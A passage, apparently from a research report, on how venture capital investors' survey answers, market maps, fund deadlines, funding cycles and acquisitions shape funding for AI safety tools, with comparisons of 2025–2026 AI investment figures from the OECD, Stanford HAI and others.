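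Return targets are a smaller obstacle for safety tools than fund size. Among investors in the survey who set a target multiple, early-stage investors wanted 7.5 times their money on average, and late-stage investors wanted 3.2 times. Suppose a fund pays $3 million for 20% of a startup that makes AI testing software, and later rounds reduce its stake to about 14.5%. The fund makes 7.5 times its money if the company sells for about $156 million. A $250 million sale would easily beat that target, but the proceeds would still be small for a $500 million fund. Large funds in the survey wanted a lower multiple than small funds did, 4.9 compared with 6.2.

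When investors decide what price to offer, they look mainly at the expected exit, which 86% called important and 46% ranked first. Prices of comparable companies came second. Among early-stage firms, 31% don't forecast a company's cash flows, and 44% of all firms said they often make gut decisions. These habits favour products that resemble something an acquirer has already bought. An investor can price a company that makes coding assistants by comparing it with similar companies, but the first company to sell a new kind of AI monitor has no obvious comparison.

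In 29 interviews after the survey, investors disagreed about whether to follow fashion. Some told Gompers and colleagues that they looked for hot sectors because their limited partners paid them to. Others avoided hot sectors, and a third group said it took the best deals wherever it found them. If all three groups are still active, an unfashionable safety company should find an investor willing to consider it, though that investor may not have enough money for its later rounds.

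### How their choices compare with an algorithm's

Gompers and colleagues found some signs that investors answered their survey honestly, though honest investors can still be wrong about what predicts success. More than 90% of respondents thought that unicorns, private companies valued at over $1 billion, were overvalued, and those who had invested in one were just as likely to say so.

Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, tested this with French government data on 121,936 companies from four groups of founders who started between 1998 and 2010. Most venture databases leave out companies that never received venture money, so researchers can't use them to study what investors missed. The French data include both kinds of company, and they cover the founder and business at the start and the company's later performance in tax records. Lyonnet and Stern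 trained an algorithm on the first three groups to predict performance from facts an investor could easily have learned at the outset, then tested it on the 2010 group.

Investors' choices largely matched the algorithm's predictions. The median venture-backed company ranked higher than 83% of all companies on its predicted chance of an exit. But investors also backed some companies that the algorithm correctly predicted would do badly, and passed over others that it correctly predicted would do well. Dropping the half of their portfolios that the algorithm ranked lower would have raised the average multiple on their money by an estimated 40%. Choosing only from the algorithm's top 1% would have raised it by nearly 200%, or by 50% if they had kept to the industries and places where venture funds already invested.

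These gains are estimates because nobody knows what a fund would have earned on a company it never backed. In slides for a March 2025 workshop, Lyonnet and Stern give the formula they used:

multiple = (revenue at age five × industry valuation multiple × share bought × 0.75) ÷ amount invested

The 0.75 allows for later rounds that shrink the investor's stake. If a company has revenue of €2 million and companies in its industry sell for five times revenue, a fund that paid €500,000 for 20% would get three times its money after this adjustment. Assuming that investors got median terms on their own choices, the algorithm's choices would lose their advantage only if the terms on them were among the worst 8% of deals. This matters because the companies investors missed may have been too expensive.

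Some of the missed companies may never have wanted venture money. Lyonnet and Stern repeated the comparison for only those founders who wanted to hire, expected growth or reported a shortage of finance, and found that the gap narrowed but remained sizable. Investors also know things that are not in the data, such as how a founder behaves in a meeting, but they still backed predictably weak companies.

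Investors' mistakes favored graduates of elite schools, founders based in Paris and men. For elite-school graduates, the chance of receiving funding exceeded what their predicted performance justified by three times the ordinary rate of venture backing. The excess was twice the ordinary rate for Paris founders and 1.4 times for men. Founders in these groups did succeed more often, but investors gave these traits too much weight.

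Lyonnet and Stern attribute this to stereotypes with a "kernel of truth". Suppose one founder in a hundred builds an outstanding company, and 40% of those founders went to an elite school, compared with 5% of other founders. A founder from an elite school then has a 7.5% chance of building an outstanding company, compared with 1% for all founders. An investor who thinks of elite graduates as typical winners may greatly overestimate that chance and overlook the 60% of outstanding founders who went elsewhere.

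Investors may treat products in the same way. After a few coding assistants become enormously valuable, investors may start to see being a coding assistant as a sign of success, while AI testing software has no well-known success to resemble. The French study didn't examine this, and its companies predate generative AI by more than a decade. It shows that well-paid professionals overlook good companies, which makes investor neglect plausible, but it doesn't show that safety companies are among those overlooked.

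Better data might not help unfamiliar products, because an algorithm trained on past exits has little to learn from in a category that has had none. Bonelli's *Data-driven Investors* found that venture firms that adopted tools such as machine learning shifted toward startups similar to ones that investors had already explored. Among those startups, the firms became better at avoiding failures but less likely to pick a rare major success.

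### What investors say about AI safety

In late 2025, Reframe Venture, a network for responsible investing, put an open call in its newsletter for venture capitalists to answer a survey about AI. It hoped for 100 replies and got 56. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that over 90% of respondents saw major investment opportunities in AI infrastructure that prioritises responsible design, including assurance systems and governance tools, and 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially.

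They were much less confident in their own judgement. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, by the survey's research lead, reports that only 14% (about 8 of the 56 people) rated their firm's ability to assess AI risk as good. Only 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house. If these answers are typical, investors face the same problem as buyers who can't tell a good guardrail from a bad one. An investor may like the idea of safety tools but back none because she can't judge the companies.

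There is good reason to doubt that the answers are typical, because people who volunteer for a survey from a responsible-investing network probably care about the subject already. The organisations behind this one also promote such investments. Calling a field an opportunity doesn't commit an investor to putting money into it. The number of the 56 who had bought shares in a safety company would be far more informative, but neither Fehlinger nor ImpactAlpha reports it. An investor could truthfully have given the same answers while expecting customers to buy these tools only in ten years' time, after her fund had to sell its shares.

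The limited partners who supply the money also express concern. In a survey of American and European limited partners that Fehlinger (2025) describes in *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI*, 75% considered the negative externalities of data and AI a significant long-term investment risk. About half of the 56 venture investors expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised a fund. It's less clear whether this concern changes what gets funded. The venture capitalists in Gompers and colleagues' survey believed that limited partners cared mainly about absolute returns, and a firm's share of the profits doesn't depend on how safe its companies are.

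An earlier study chose firms by their activity in AI, so it did not rely on volunteers. Amnesty International USA's *Digitally Divided* (2023) examined the 10 venture funds and two startup accelerators that invested most actively in generative AI. *Silicon Shadows*, by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, summarises the results as showing that leading venture firms had not put basic human rights checks in place. Both organisations campaign for such checks, and a firm without them can still invest in AI security for profit. Still, the two surveys together suggest that the largest AI investors differ from the people who answer questionnaires about responsible AI.

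### Which categories the first AI maps contained

Published theses and market maps show what investors choose to emphasise when no researcher is prompting them. The leading American venture firm Sequoia Capital published *Generative AI* in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. The essay began by arguing that billions of people do knowledge or creative work, so a tool that made them even 10% more efficient could be worth trillions of dollars. It listed applications from copywriting to game design and ended with a "Call for Startups" and two partners' email addresses. It mentioned trust and safety once, with copyright and costs, among questions that were "far from resolved".

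In January 2023, Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado of Andreessen Horowitz asked in *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?* which companies would capture the value that generative AI creates, a question of appropriability. They divided the industry into applications, models and infrastructure (cloud services and chips), and thought that infrastructure was earning the most. They left tools for operating language models to a later post because that market had not yet settled. They mentioned harm only when discussing why many model developers had organised as public benefit corporations or capped their investors' profits.

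The later post, *Emerging Architectures for LLM Applications* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023), divided the software around a large language model (LLM) into 14 categories, two of which contained safety tools. "Logging / LLMops" held products that record and evaluate a model's answers. "Validation" included Guardrails, which checks a model's outputs, and Rebuff, which looks for planted instructions (prompt injection).

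Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI’s Act Two* revised the market map the firm had published a year earlier. The new version sorted applications by use and added a separate chart of developer tools. *Generative AI Market Map and 5-Layer Tech Stack*, from NFX, another venture firm, covered more than 550 companies and sorted the technology into five layers.

| Document | Categories it describes | Evaluation | Interpretability | Security |
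|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital, September 2022 | Models for text, code, images, speech, video and 3D, and other domains; applications in copywriting, specialist writing, coding, art, gaming, advertising, design and social media | None | None | None; "trust & safety" is an open question |
| Bornstein and colleagues, January 2023 | Applications, models, infrastructure | None; postpones operating tools | None | None |
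| Bornstein and Radovanovic, June 2023 | Data pipelines, embedding models, vector databases, playgrounds, orchestration, plugins, caches, logging, validation, app hosting, proprietary models, open models, two kinds of cloud | Within "Logging / LLMops" | None | Within "Validation" |
| Sequoia Capital, 2023 | Applications by use; techniques and tools for developers | Among "New developer tools and application frameworks" | Not in the text | Not in the text |
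| NFX, undated | General models, specific models, hyperlocal models, operating systems or APIs, applications | No layer | No layer | No layer |

Evaluation and security first appear in these documents in June 2023, and neither has a category under its own name. Interpretability never appears. The dated documents are all from the first year of the boom, so they show how the categories began but not how investors sorted companies later. By late 2026, Andreessen Horowitz's website displayed Bornstein and Radovanovic's post beside newer essays such as "The New Security Agenda", which suggests that security had become a subject of its own.

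The 2023 labels also reflect the expected customers, who were developers building on existing models. Bornstein and Radovanovic explain that these developers used evaluation tools mostly to improve their prompts or choose a model. Those uses are quality control, and none of the examples tests a model for dangerous abilities. They also report that nearly every developer they spoke to started with OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't inspect the internal workings of those models, so a startup selling interpretability software would have had little to offer these developers. That may explain the absence of such software better than the idea that investors overlooked it.

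### How a map could fulfil its own prediction

A market map can influence the market it describes if enough people act on it. Founders may choose a product because it fits a category that investors have said they want. NFX directly encourages this by telling founders to decide which layers to include in their product and inviting them to talk to the firm. Workweek's *AI Arrives* (2022), written within days of Sequoia's first essay, described Sequoia as "literally requesting people start new AI companies".

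Later investors can reinforce the category. Once several startups share a label, a fund that missed the first one can look for the category's leader and use the other startups' valuations as a guide. Customers may then adopt the label in their budgets. A bank with a budget for "AI security" can buy a guardrail without anyone having to justify a new kind of spending, but the seller of an interpretability tool first has to persuade the bank that it needs one.

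A seed investor's guess about later investors can be enough to start this process. Suppose a startup's monitoring tool has a 40% chance of leading to a $250 million acquisition if the company can raise a Series B. The seed investor must pay $2 million for a stake that will be 5% at the sale, worth $12.5 million. If she thinks later investors are 75% likely to support this type of product, her expected proceeds are $3.75 million and she invests. If she thinks they are 25% likely to, her expected proceeds are $1.25 million and she declines, even though the product and its customers are the same. The company then never reaches a Series B, and the category still has no successful example to reassure the next investor.

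This would mean that investors neglect safety tools without any one of them making an obvious mistake. The neglect would be hard to correct, because small funds depend on other investors for later rounds and the prospect of a $250 million acquisition gives large funds little reason to invest.

### Whether the maps led the market or followed it

If maps only record what exists, companies should be common in a category before it appears on a map. This was true of the best-known categories. GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant, was already on sale when Sequoia included code generation in its 2022 essay. By January 2023, four months after the essay, Bornstein and colleagues knew of three product categories with more than $100 million in annualised revenue: image generation, copywriting and code writing. Sequoia had listed all three, but four months is too little time for companies to start because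 of an essay, build a product and reach that size.

The way investors made the maps also suggests that they were recording what companies were already building. Sequoia used additions and corrections from hundreds of people for the second version of its map, in October 2022, according to a partner's post reproduced in Data Phoenix's *Gen AI market map by Sequoia Capital venture investors*. Bornstein and Radovanovic built their 14 categories from conversations with founders and engineers. Among the people they thanked were the creators of two products on their chart, Harrison Chase of LangChain and Shreya Rajpal of Guardrails.

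Bornstein and Radovanovic called agent frameworks the most important component missing from the same chart, but left them out because "agents don't really work yet". Agents still became a major part of the AI industry once they worked. This is evidence that a good product can succeed without its own category on a chart, although the post devoted a whole section to agents' potential, an advantage that safety tools lacked.

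The evidence that market maps influence founders is mixed. When Sequoia Capital reviewed its thesis after a year, it reported inboxes full of near-identical pitches for "AI Salesforce" and "AI Adobe", and many areas with "more competition than opportunity". Scale Venture Partners acknowledged that its own generative AI map added to the hype. But ChatGPT came out between Sequoia's two essays and gave founders everywhere a reason to start AI companies at the same time. The pitches Sequoia describes also imitate established software products more than categories on a map.

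Sequoia got some of its predictions wrong, which suggests that even an influential investor can't make a prediction come true just by publishing it. It expected different companies to train models and build applications, but the most successful early products came from companies that did both. It also expected user data to protect startups against competitors, but later found that protection weak.

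The evidence therefore favours the view that maps recorded the large capability categories after they had formed, since products and revenue came first. Maps could matter more for small categories, where a few investors' opinions decide whether any startup gets a Series B. A proper test would measure how the number of startups entering a category changed after it appeared on a map, and compare that with the change in similar categories the map left out. It would also have to account for products like ChatGPT that changed several categories at once.

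In June 2023, most developers Bornstein and Radovanovic spoke to had not looked closely at tools for operating their models, but the chart already had categories for logging and validation. Investors at one of the largest venture firms had noticed safety products such as evaluation tools and guardrails before most customers used them much. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for any later shortage of funding for these products, though those investors may still have judged them too small. The maps don't rule out ignorance or lack of demand as reasons for any shortage of interpretability funding.

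Market maps and published theses are also a form of advertising. Sequoia had already invested in several generative AI companies when it published its first essay, so the essay promoted companies in its portfolio as well as ideas it hoped to find. Andreessen Horowitz's posts carry a notice that the views belong to the individual authors and not to the firm. A published thesis may therefore not describe how the partners vote on a deal, and the firm's real criteria may be less flattering or less interesting to read.

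A category can be missing from a market map even when investors are funding it. A map that sorts products by use has no obvious place for a tool that tests all of them, and an investor may list an AI security company under cybersecurity. Sequoia led a funding round for Irregular, an AI security company, in 2025, although Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* still called the market "nascent". A few small funds have made safety their stated mission. Investors also have a reason to leave their best ideas off a public map, because a fund that finds a neglected category can invest at lower prices before its rivals hear about it.

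## What natural experiments show about finance and the direction of innovation

ChatGPT drew founders and investors into AI at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the money shaped the products or followed them. The same problem arose before AI because venture money goes to technologies that already look promising. Investment in a technology and its development would therefore rise together even if investors had no influence over what gets built. Comparing funded startups with similar unfunded ones doesn't solve this. As Tuck School of Business' *Flying High* points out, the funded companies may do better because of the money, or because the investor's research revealed something that outsiders couldn't see.

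Researchers can't assign venture funding at random, so they look for natural experiments, which are events that change the supply of money, or the conditions attached to it, for reasons unrelated to the startups' prospects. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, use new airline routes. In the 1980s, partners at a venture firm near Boston had to change planes in Chicago to visit Anesta, a drug company they backed in Salt Lake City, until Delta introduced a direct flight in 1988.

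Suppose Anesta's patents then rose from four a year to seven, while those of companies with no new flight rose from four to six. This comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, would attribute one of Anesta's three extra patents to the flight. The estimate could still be misleading if Salt Lake City was booming, so Bernstein and his colleagues also compare Anesta with local companies such as Systemed, whose New York investor had always had a direct flight.

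Finance plausibly affects the kind of innovation as well as the amount. It wouldn't matter who supplied the money if every worthwhile project got funded, but Kerr and Nanda (2014) note in *Financing Innovation* that nobody knows the odds on a new technology and that a founder usually knows more about it than the investor does. Investors therefore rely on rules of thumb, and their backgrounds and incentives affect which projects they fund.

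### When money is plentiful

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American startups that raised their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004, tracking them through the end of 2010. They called a market hot when many other startups got their first funding in the same quarter. A startup's chance of bankruptcy rose from 20% if it was first funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to 35% if it was first funded in a fairly busy one (the 75th).

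The extra failures could come from carelessness or from deliberately taking bigger risks. If investors were backing riskier ideas and not just being careless, their successes should also be bigger. Among startups that reached the stock market, those from the busier quarter were worth about $54 million more on the day they listed, in a sample where the median was $151 million. They also had more patents, and later inventors cited those patents more often.

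Startups funded in busy quarters were less likely to go public, so those that did may have met a higher standard. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf reduce this problem by comparing companies that went public in the same year, and they find a similar pattern when they count every known sale above $50 million.

Good ideas might also have caused the hot markets. To account for this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked only at the part of venture activity that earlier fundraising by buyout funds could predict. Buyout funds buy established companies, often with borrowed money. Pension funds and endowments tend to set aside one sum for both buyout and venture funds, so a good year for buyout funds sends more money to venture funds too, for reasons that have little to do with what startups are inventing. The effects grew larger under this method. The same investors made riskier choices when money was plentiful,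 and the experienced ones had the bigger successes. The method would fail if something else, such as general optimism, drove both buyout fundraising and the riskiness of startups two years later.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's explanation is that a seed investor has to guess whether later investors will have money. In a separate model of this risk, they show that investors who expect funding to become scarce shift toward less innovative companies. Investors could protect a startup by giving it more money upfront, but then they lose the chance to stop before investing much if it goes badly, and that chance is worth most for unusual ideas. In hot markets, Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan, "everything that would have been funded before gets funded", and more radical projects get money as well.

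Kerr and Nanda describe a study by Nanda and Nicholas that compared American counties where many banks suspended business during the Great Depression with counties where few did. Companies in the worst-hit counties patented less and turned from experimental work to small improvements, though only in industries that needed a lot of capital. Patenting soon recovered, but between 1947 and 2008, inventors cited the 1930s patents of companies in hard-hit counties less than those of companies elsewhere.

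### When the first test becomes cheap

Before 2006, a founder whose website might attract a million users had to buy servers for them before knowing whether anyone would come. Amazon then began renting out computing power by the hour, which helped companies that sold services over the web but did almost nothing for companies that made drugs or semiconductors. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) used this difference to study 8,961 startups that raised their first money between 2002 and 2010. They sorted whole industries into the two groups because individual startups choose whether to rent computing.

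First funding rounds in the web industries shrank by 15% to 27%, or $670,000 to $1.3 million, relative to those in the other industries. Three years after the first round, the total money raised no longer differed between the two groups. Renting servers had reduced the cost of finding out whether a business worked, but not the cost of running a large one.

| Startups raising their first venture money, per year | 2002–2005 | 2006–2010 | Increase |
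|---|---|---|---|
| Industries that gained from cloud computing | about 375 | over 700 | about 87% |
| Other industries | about 350 | about 450 | about 29% |

A simple model shows why cheap tests change which startups get money. An investor pays X to find out whether an idea works and, if it does, another Y to build the business. The business is then worth V with probability p, and otherwise nothing. The investor should pay for the test only if the chance of passing it is at least

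X ÷ (pV − Y)

Suppose a startup must pass a test before investors fund a $10 million second stage, and a startup that passes has a 40% chance of becoming a company worth $100 million. To break even, investors need the startup to have a 13.3% chance of passing if the test costs $4 million, but only a 6.7% chance if it costs $2 million. Halving the cost of the test therefore makes a startup with a 10% chance of passing worth funding, even if its product and customers stay the same.

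As the model predicts, investors backed more long shots. After 2006, startups in the web industries had younger, less experienced founders and were more likely to fail. Those that reached a second round had gained 15% to 20% more in value since the first than expected from the comparison. Investors in these industries also spread themselves more thinly, a strategy known in the investment business as "spray and pray". Those who had been active before 2006 became 21% less likely to take a board seat in a first round.

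Other events could have had similar effects. Ewens and colleagues therefore left out startups connected with smartphones, then the financial crisis year of 2009, and got much the same results. When they pretended the change had come a year earlier or later, the effects were no longer significant.

The table also shows a limit to how far cheap software drew money away from other fields. A boom in one kind of product can reduce another's share of funding without reducing the amount it receives. The web industries' share of newly funded startups rose from about 52% to 61%, but the number of startups funded in the other industries rose too, and Ewens and colleagues found no sign that funds specialising in those industries had raised less.

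### What investors do after the first cheque

Investors choose startups and also influence them afterward. New airline routes isolate this later influence because the investor has already chosen the company when the flights begin. Bernstein and colleagues had data on 22,986 companies and 3,158 lead investors between 1977 and 2006. In 1,131 cases, a new route shortened the round trip between company and investor, by an average of 126 minutes.

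The affected companies then produced 3.1% more patents, with 5.8% more citations per patent. Their chance of going public in a given year rose by about 1%, and their chance of either going public or being bought in a sizeable acquisition rose by 1.4%. Most of the change came one to two years after the flights began and was concentrated among lead investors, who do most of the supervising. It also appeared when the new route came from an airline merger or a new hub, which no small venture firm could have arranged.

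In a survey for the same study, 83% of the venture capitalists who replied said they would visit a company more often if they could fly there directly. Only 306 of the 2,109 alumni contacted took part, but the result fits common sense.

Cutting investors' travel by about two hours had modest effects on how much a company invents and how well it does. The study can't show whether visiting investors push companies toward one product over another. It does suggest that funding helps a company less without investors' attention, which matters if investors respond to cheap software by backing more startups and joining fewer boards.

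### When time runs short

A venture fund with a ten-year term has less time left to invest and exit as it ages. *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014) covers the investments of 3,435 funds between 1980 and 2010. Compared with funds in their first three years, older funds chose companies that were 3.5 years older and had already raised more rounds. Companies backed by funds with more time left increased their stock of patents faster, either because those funds chose more inventive companies or because they invested at an earlier, more productive stage.

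Barrot also looked at corporate investors and "evergreen" funds, which usually have no fixed end date. Their choices didn't change with age, which suggests that the deadline caused the shift in other funds, rather than something else that comes with age, such as experience. The shift toward mature companies was stronger among experienced venture firms and weaker in hot markets, when investors could sell their companies sooner.

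Venture fundraising comes in waves, so in some periods most of the available money sits in ageing funds and founders can't easily turn to a young one. The companies that get their first venture money in those periods are older than at other times. A startup that needs eight years of research may fail to raise money because it sought funding in one of these periods.

Corporate investors could fill some of the gap. Barrot cites a finding by Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian that companies backed by corporate venture capital patent more than companies backed by independent funds. They attribute this to corporate investors' greater tolerance of early failure. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from changes in airline routes, because corporations may pick startups that already have a lot to patent. Patent counts also can't show whether a corporation steered a startup toward products that suit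 its own business.

Going public can also change what a company invents. Kerr and Nanda report a second study by Bernstein, who compared companies that completed a planned stock market listing with companies that withdrew because share prices happened to fall in the two months after they filed. Those that listed produced as many patents as before, but the patents' novelty, judged by later citations, dropped by 40%. Some of the most productive scientists left, and those who stayed changed the kind of work they did.

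Cancer research shows how a deadline can affect a whole field. Budish, Roin and Williams, in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research*, compared private research on cancers at different stages and found that companies invested more where trials were short. Patients with late-stage cancer usually have less time to live, so researchers can soon tell whether a drug extends their lives. Trials of drugs for early-stage cancer may take many years, and trials of drugs that prevent cancer take longer still. Medical Xpress (2015) reports the researchers' estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost 890,000 years of life because of missing long-term research. That figure depends on assumptions about what the missing drugs would have achieved.

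Budish and colleagues name two possible causes. Companies may be impatient, or the patent system may penalise slow research. A patent typically lasts 20 years from filing. A drug that needs 5 years of trials therefore has 15 years of protected sales, while one that needs 15 years has only 5, so even a perfectly patient company would choose the first drug.

Three possible remedies are subsidies for neglected research, changes to patents, and surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for survival. A surrogate helps only if it predicts outcomes patients care about. *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care* argues that some regulators have accepted measures, such as tumour shrinkage, that don't reliably predict those outcomes.

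### When the buyer is a competitor

When a larger company buys a startup, it also decides what happens to the product. In the early 2000s, the American drug company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug that treats infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it.

In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) tried to find out how often companies buy competing drug projects and shut them down. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies before and after any change of owner. They counted an acquisition as overlapping if the buyer already sold or was developing a drug that treated the same kind of illness in the same way. Development was 23.4% less likely to continue after an overlapping acquisition than after other acquisitions, although the two groups of projects had looked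 alike beforehand. The difference was concentrated among buyers with few competitors and many years left on their own patents, which would lose the most money to a new rival.

"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were meant to end a competing project. Deals between companies with overlapping projects also clustered just below the price at which companies had to notify American competition authorities.

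Cunningham and colleagues test several innocent explanations. Buyers might keep the best of several projects and drop the rest, but the pattern also holds when the acquired company has only one drug. Buyers might want the scientists, but only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive. Buyers might be picking up failing projects cheaply, but the overlapping projects had not been declining before the sale and sold for no less on average.

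*"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, an article from the economics consultancy Economists Incorporated, offers another explanation for why companies stop developing acquired drugs that are similar to their own. A company that already sells a similar drug may realise sooner that a new one won't work. The article calls the evidence strongly suggestive but not definitive. Better knowledge would explain why these buyers stop early. It explains less well why they do so mainly when they have a monopoly to protect, since a company with many competitors understands its own kind of drug just as well.

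Even if the estimate is right, the overall effect on innovation is uncertain. The hope of selling to an incumbent encourages people to start drug companies. It may also encourage them to develop products similar to existing ones, because incumbents will pay to get rid of a competing product.

Among internet platforms, the prospect of a sale may discourage investment instead. In *Kill Zone* (2020), Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales argue that customers hesitate to switch to a new social network if they expect a large platform to buy it and merge it into its own service. The startup therefore gains users slowly and is worth less, even to a buyer. They found that venture investment in similar startups fell after major acquisitions by Facebook and Google. But investment may also have fallen because the category's best company was gone or its fastest growth was over, since acquisitions tend to come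 at about that time. Prado and Bauer (2022) studied a larger set of acquisitions by big technology companies and found that venture funding rose afterward, though only briefly. The evidence for a kill zone is therefore weaker than the evidence for killer acquisitions, where researchers could observe individual projects being stopped.

### What carries over to AI safety tools

The four startup studies cover investments made no later than 2010, long before generative AI. They show that changes in available money, costs and deadlines can alter what investors back, even when the ideas stay the same. Investors could therefore neglect safety tools, but how much they do so depends on the tool.

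A guardrail startup resembles the web companies that gained from cloud computing because it can rent computing power and, within weeks, show a bank how many planted instructions its product blocks. An interpretability startup might have to spend $12 million on research before it knows whether its method works. With the same $100 million prize as in the earlier example, investors would need a 40% chance of success at the first stage, six times the chance they would need for a guardrail that costs $2 million to test. They could therefore favour guardrails without any opinion about which tool would do more for safety.

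Cancer drugs are a less exact comparison because the law requires long trials before a company can sell a drug, while most AI software can go on sale as soon as it runs. Patents also matter less in software, so the limited patent term explains little there, but the venture fund's own deadline still applies. A drug that passes its trials comes with evidence that doctors and insurers accept, which lets investors estimate its value, as Lerner and Nanda observed. A startup that sells AI monitoring can reach the market years sooner but may still have no convincing way to show that its product works.

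The delay may come later, when customers try to judge what they have bought. Suppose each hospital that uses AI agents has a 2% risk of a serious accident every year, and a monitoring tool halves it. After five years, a hundred hospitals without the tool would have had about ten accidents and a hundred with it about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By contrast, a programmer can judge a coding assistant in an afternoon. Like drugs that prevent cancer, tools that prevent rare accidents take years to evaluate, even though no regulator makes anyone wait for the results.

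Test scores are the obvious shortcut for measuring protection, but like tumour shrinkage, they can improve without a matching improvement in the outcome that matters. A guardrail that stops 95% of the attacks on a published list may do much worse against attackers who have read the list. If investors and customers rely on such scores, startups will have a reason to improve the score instead of the protection.

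The results on killer acquisitions apply only where the buyer and the startup compete. An AI laboratory that buys a testing company doesn't remove a rival to its chatbot, so it has little reason to shut the work down. A security vendor that already sells a guardrail has more reason to drop a second one it buys. A laboratory might also keep developing a tool but stop selling it to others. Cunningham and colleagues' method would count that tool as still in development, even though its other customers had lost access to it.

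The AI boom should also make investors more willing to back unusual safety companies, if it resembles the booms that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied. They measured how hot the market was by the number of startups receiving their first funding, whereas much of the money in 2026 has gone into very large deals for a few companies. An investor considering an interpretability startup cares whether others will fund its next round, and a record year for the largest AI laboratories may do little to reassure her.

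## What the funding figures show, and how far they can be trusted

A small number of companies received most of the record investment in AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts $258.7 billion of venture investment in AI companies in 2025, or 61% of all venture investment worldwide. Deals above $100 million made up 73% of the AI total, and the five largest deals made up about a quarter. The median AI deal was $5 million.

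AI's share of venture capital doubled from 30% in 2022 to about 60% in 2025, but the amount invested in AI barely passed its earlier peak of $257.3 billion in 2021. Venture investment outside AI fell from roughly $550 billion in 2021 to $168 billion in 2025. AI's share has grown since 2021 almost entirely because investors put less money into other fields.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a higher total for private investment in AI in 2025, $344.7 billion. It counts private equity deals as well as venture capital and uses a different data supplier. No supplier has a complete list of private deals. Estimates of venture investment across all sectors in 2025 range from the OECD's $427.1 billion to PitchBook's $512 billion (SiliconANGLE, *PitchBook*, 2026). The data firm Crunchbase's estimate is $440 billion (Riley, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*,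 2026).

AI funding totals also depend on which companies count as AI companies. The OECD decides this partly by searching company descriptions for keywords. A logistics startup could therefore enter the total by adding AI keywords to its description, without changing its product.

### Why two counts of generative AI disagree

For generative AI, the OECD counts $35.3 billion in 2025 and Stanford HAI counts $170.9 billion. Most of the gap probably comes from how each source classifies the companies that train large models. Private equity can't plausibly explain it, because the two totals for AI as a whole differ by only a third.

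The OECD places Anthropic, Mistral and xAI in the "IT infrastructure and hosting" industry, alongside data companies such as Databricks. That industry received $109.3 billion in 2025. The OECD doesn't say whether a company in it can also count as generative AI. OpenAI announced a $40 billion round in March 2025, which is more than the OECD's whole generative AI total. This suggests that the OECD leaves OpenAI out of that category, though its data may instead include only part of the round.

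Stanford HAI lists OpenAI's round among the year's large private deals, and its generative AI total is large enough to include it. Adding the OECD's figure for the whole infrastructure industry to its figure for generative AI gives $144.6 billion, much closer to Stanford HAI's total. The sum is only a rough check, since some infrastructure companies don't make models and others may belong to both categories.

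A third count shows that classification isn't the only problem. Struta (2025), using S&P Global data, reports $73.6 billion for generative AI in the first three quarters of 2025, explicitly including OpenAI and Anthropic. Matching Stanford HAI's total for the year would have required another $97 billion in the fourth quarter, more than in the first three combined.

The result of comparing safety funding with "generative AI investment" therefore depends heavily on which investment estimate is used. If safety startups raised $626 million in 2025, that was 1.8% of the OECD's figure but 0.4% of Stanford HAI's.

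### Which AI products the money went to

Stanford HAI also divides private investment into 25 areas. These were the nine largest in 2025:

| Area | Private investment in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion |
| Data management and processing | $31.6 billion |
| Internet of things | $14.6 billion |
| Medical and health care | $11.8 billion |
| Pharmaceuticals | $10.6 billion |
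| Cloud computing | $10.3 billion |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | $8.4 billion |
| AI agents | $8.0 billion |
| Autonomous vehicles | $7.9 billion |

Safety tools have no category of their own. Governance software shares the top category with the laboratories that train models, and a company that protects AI systems from attack might appear under cybersecurity. Even if all $626 million of safety funding were in the top category, it would be only 0.4% of the total, so it could double or disappear without visibly changing that total.

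The leading areas for AI investment have changed quickly. According to the OECD, AI companies in transport, including self-driving vehicles, raised $147.4 billion in venture money from 2012 to 2022, more than any other AI industry. AI companies in health care and biotechnology raised about $8 billion in 2019 and $25 billion in 2021, then $12 billion in 2023 as the pandemic faded. Infrastructure, including companies that develop AI models, has led since 2023.

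In the health care figures, investors appear to have followed demand, since the pandemic created the customers first. Funding doesn't measure what reaches the public, however. Transport had been AI's best-funded industry for a decade, and self-driving taxis still served only a few cities.

### The first nine months of 2026

Startups worldwide raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to the Crunchbase figures that Riley reports. OpenAI and Anthropic received $217 billion of it. GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026) describes a $122 billion round for OpenAI, which leaves about $95 billion for Anthropic.

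Funding then slowed. In the third quarter, AI companies took $102 billion of the $159 billion in venture funding, or 64%, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Their share had been above 70% in the second quarter. The accounting firm KPMG puts the third-quarter total higher, at $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). Stanford HAI's generative AI figure for 2025 is the same by coincidence.

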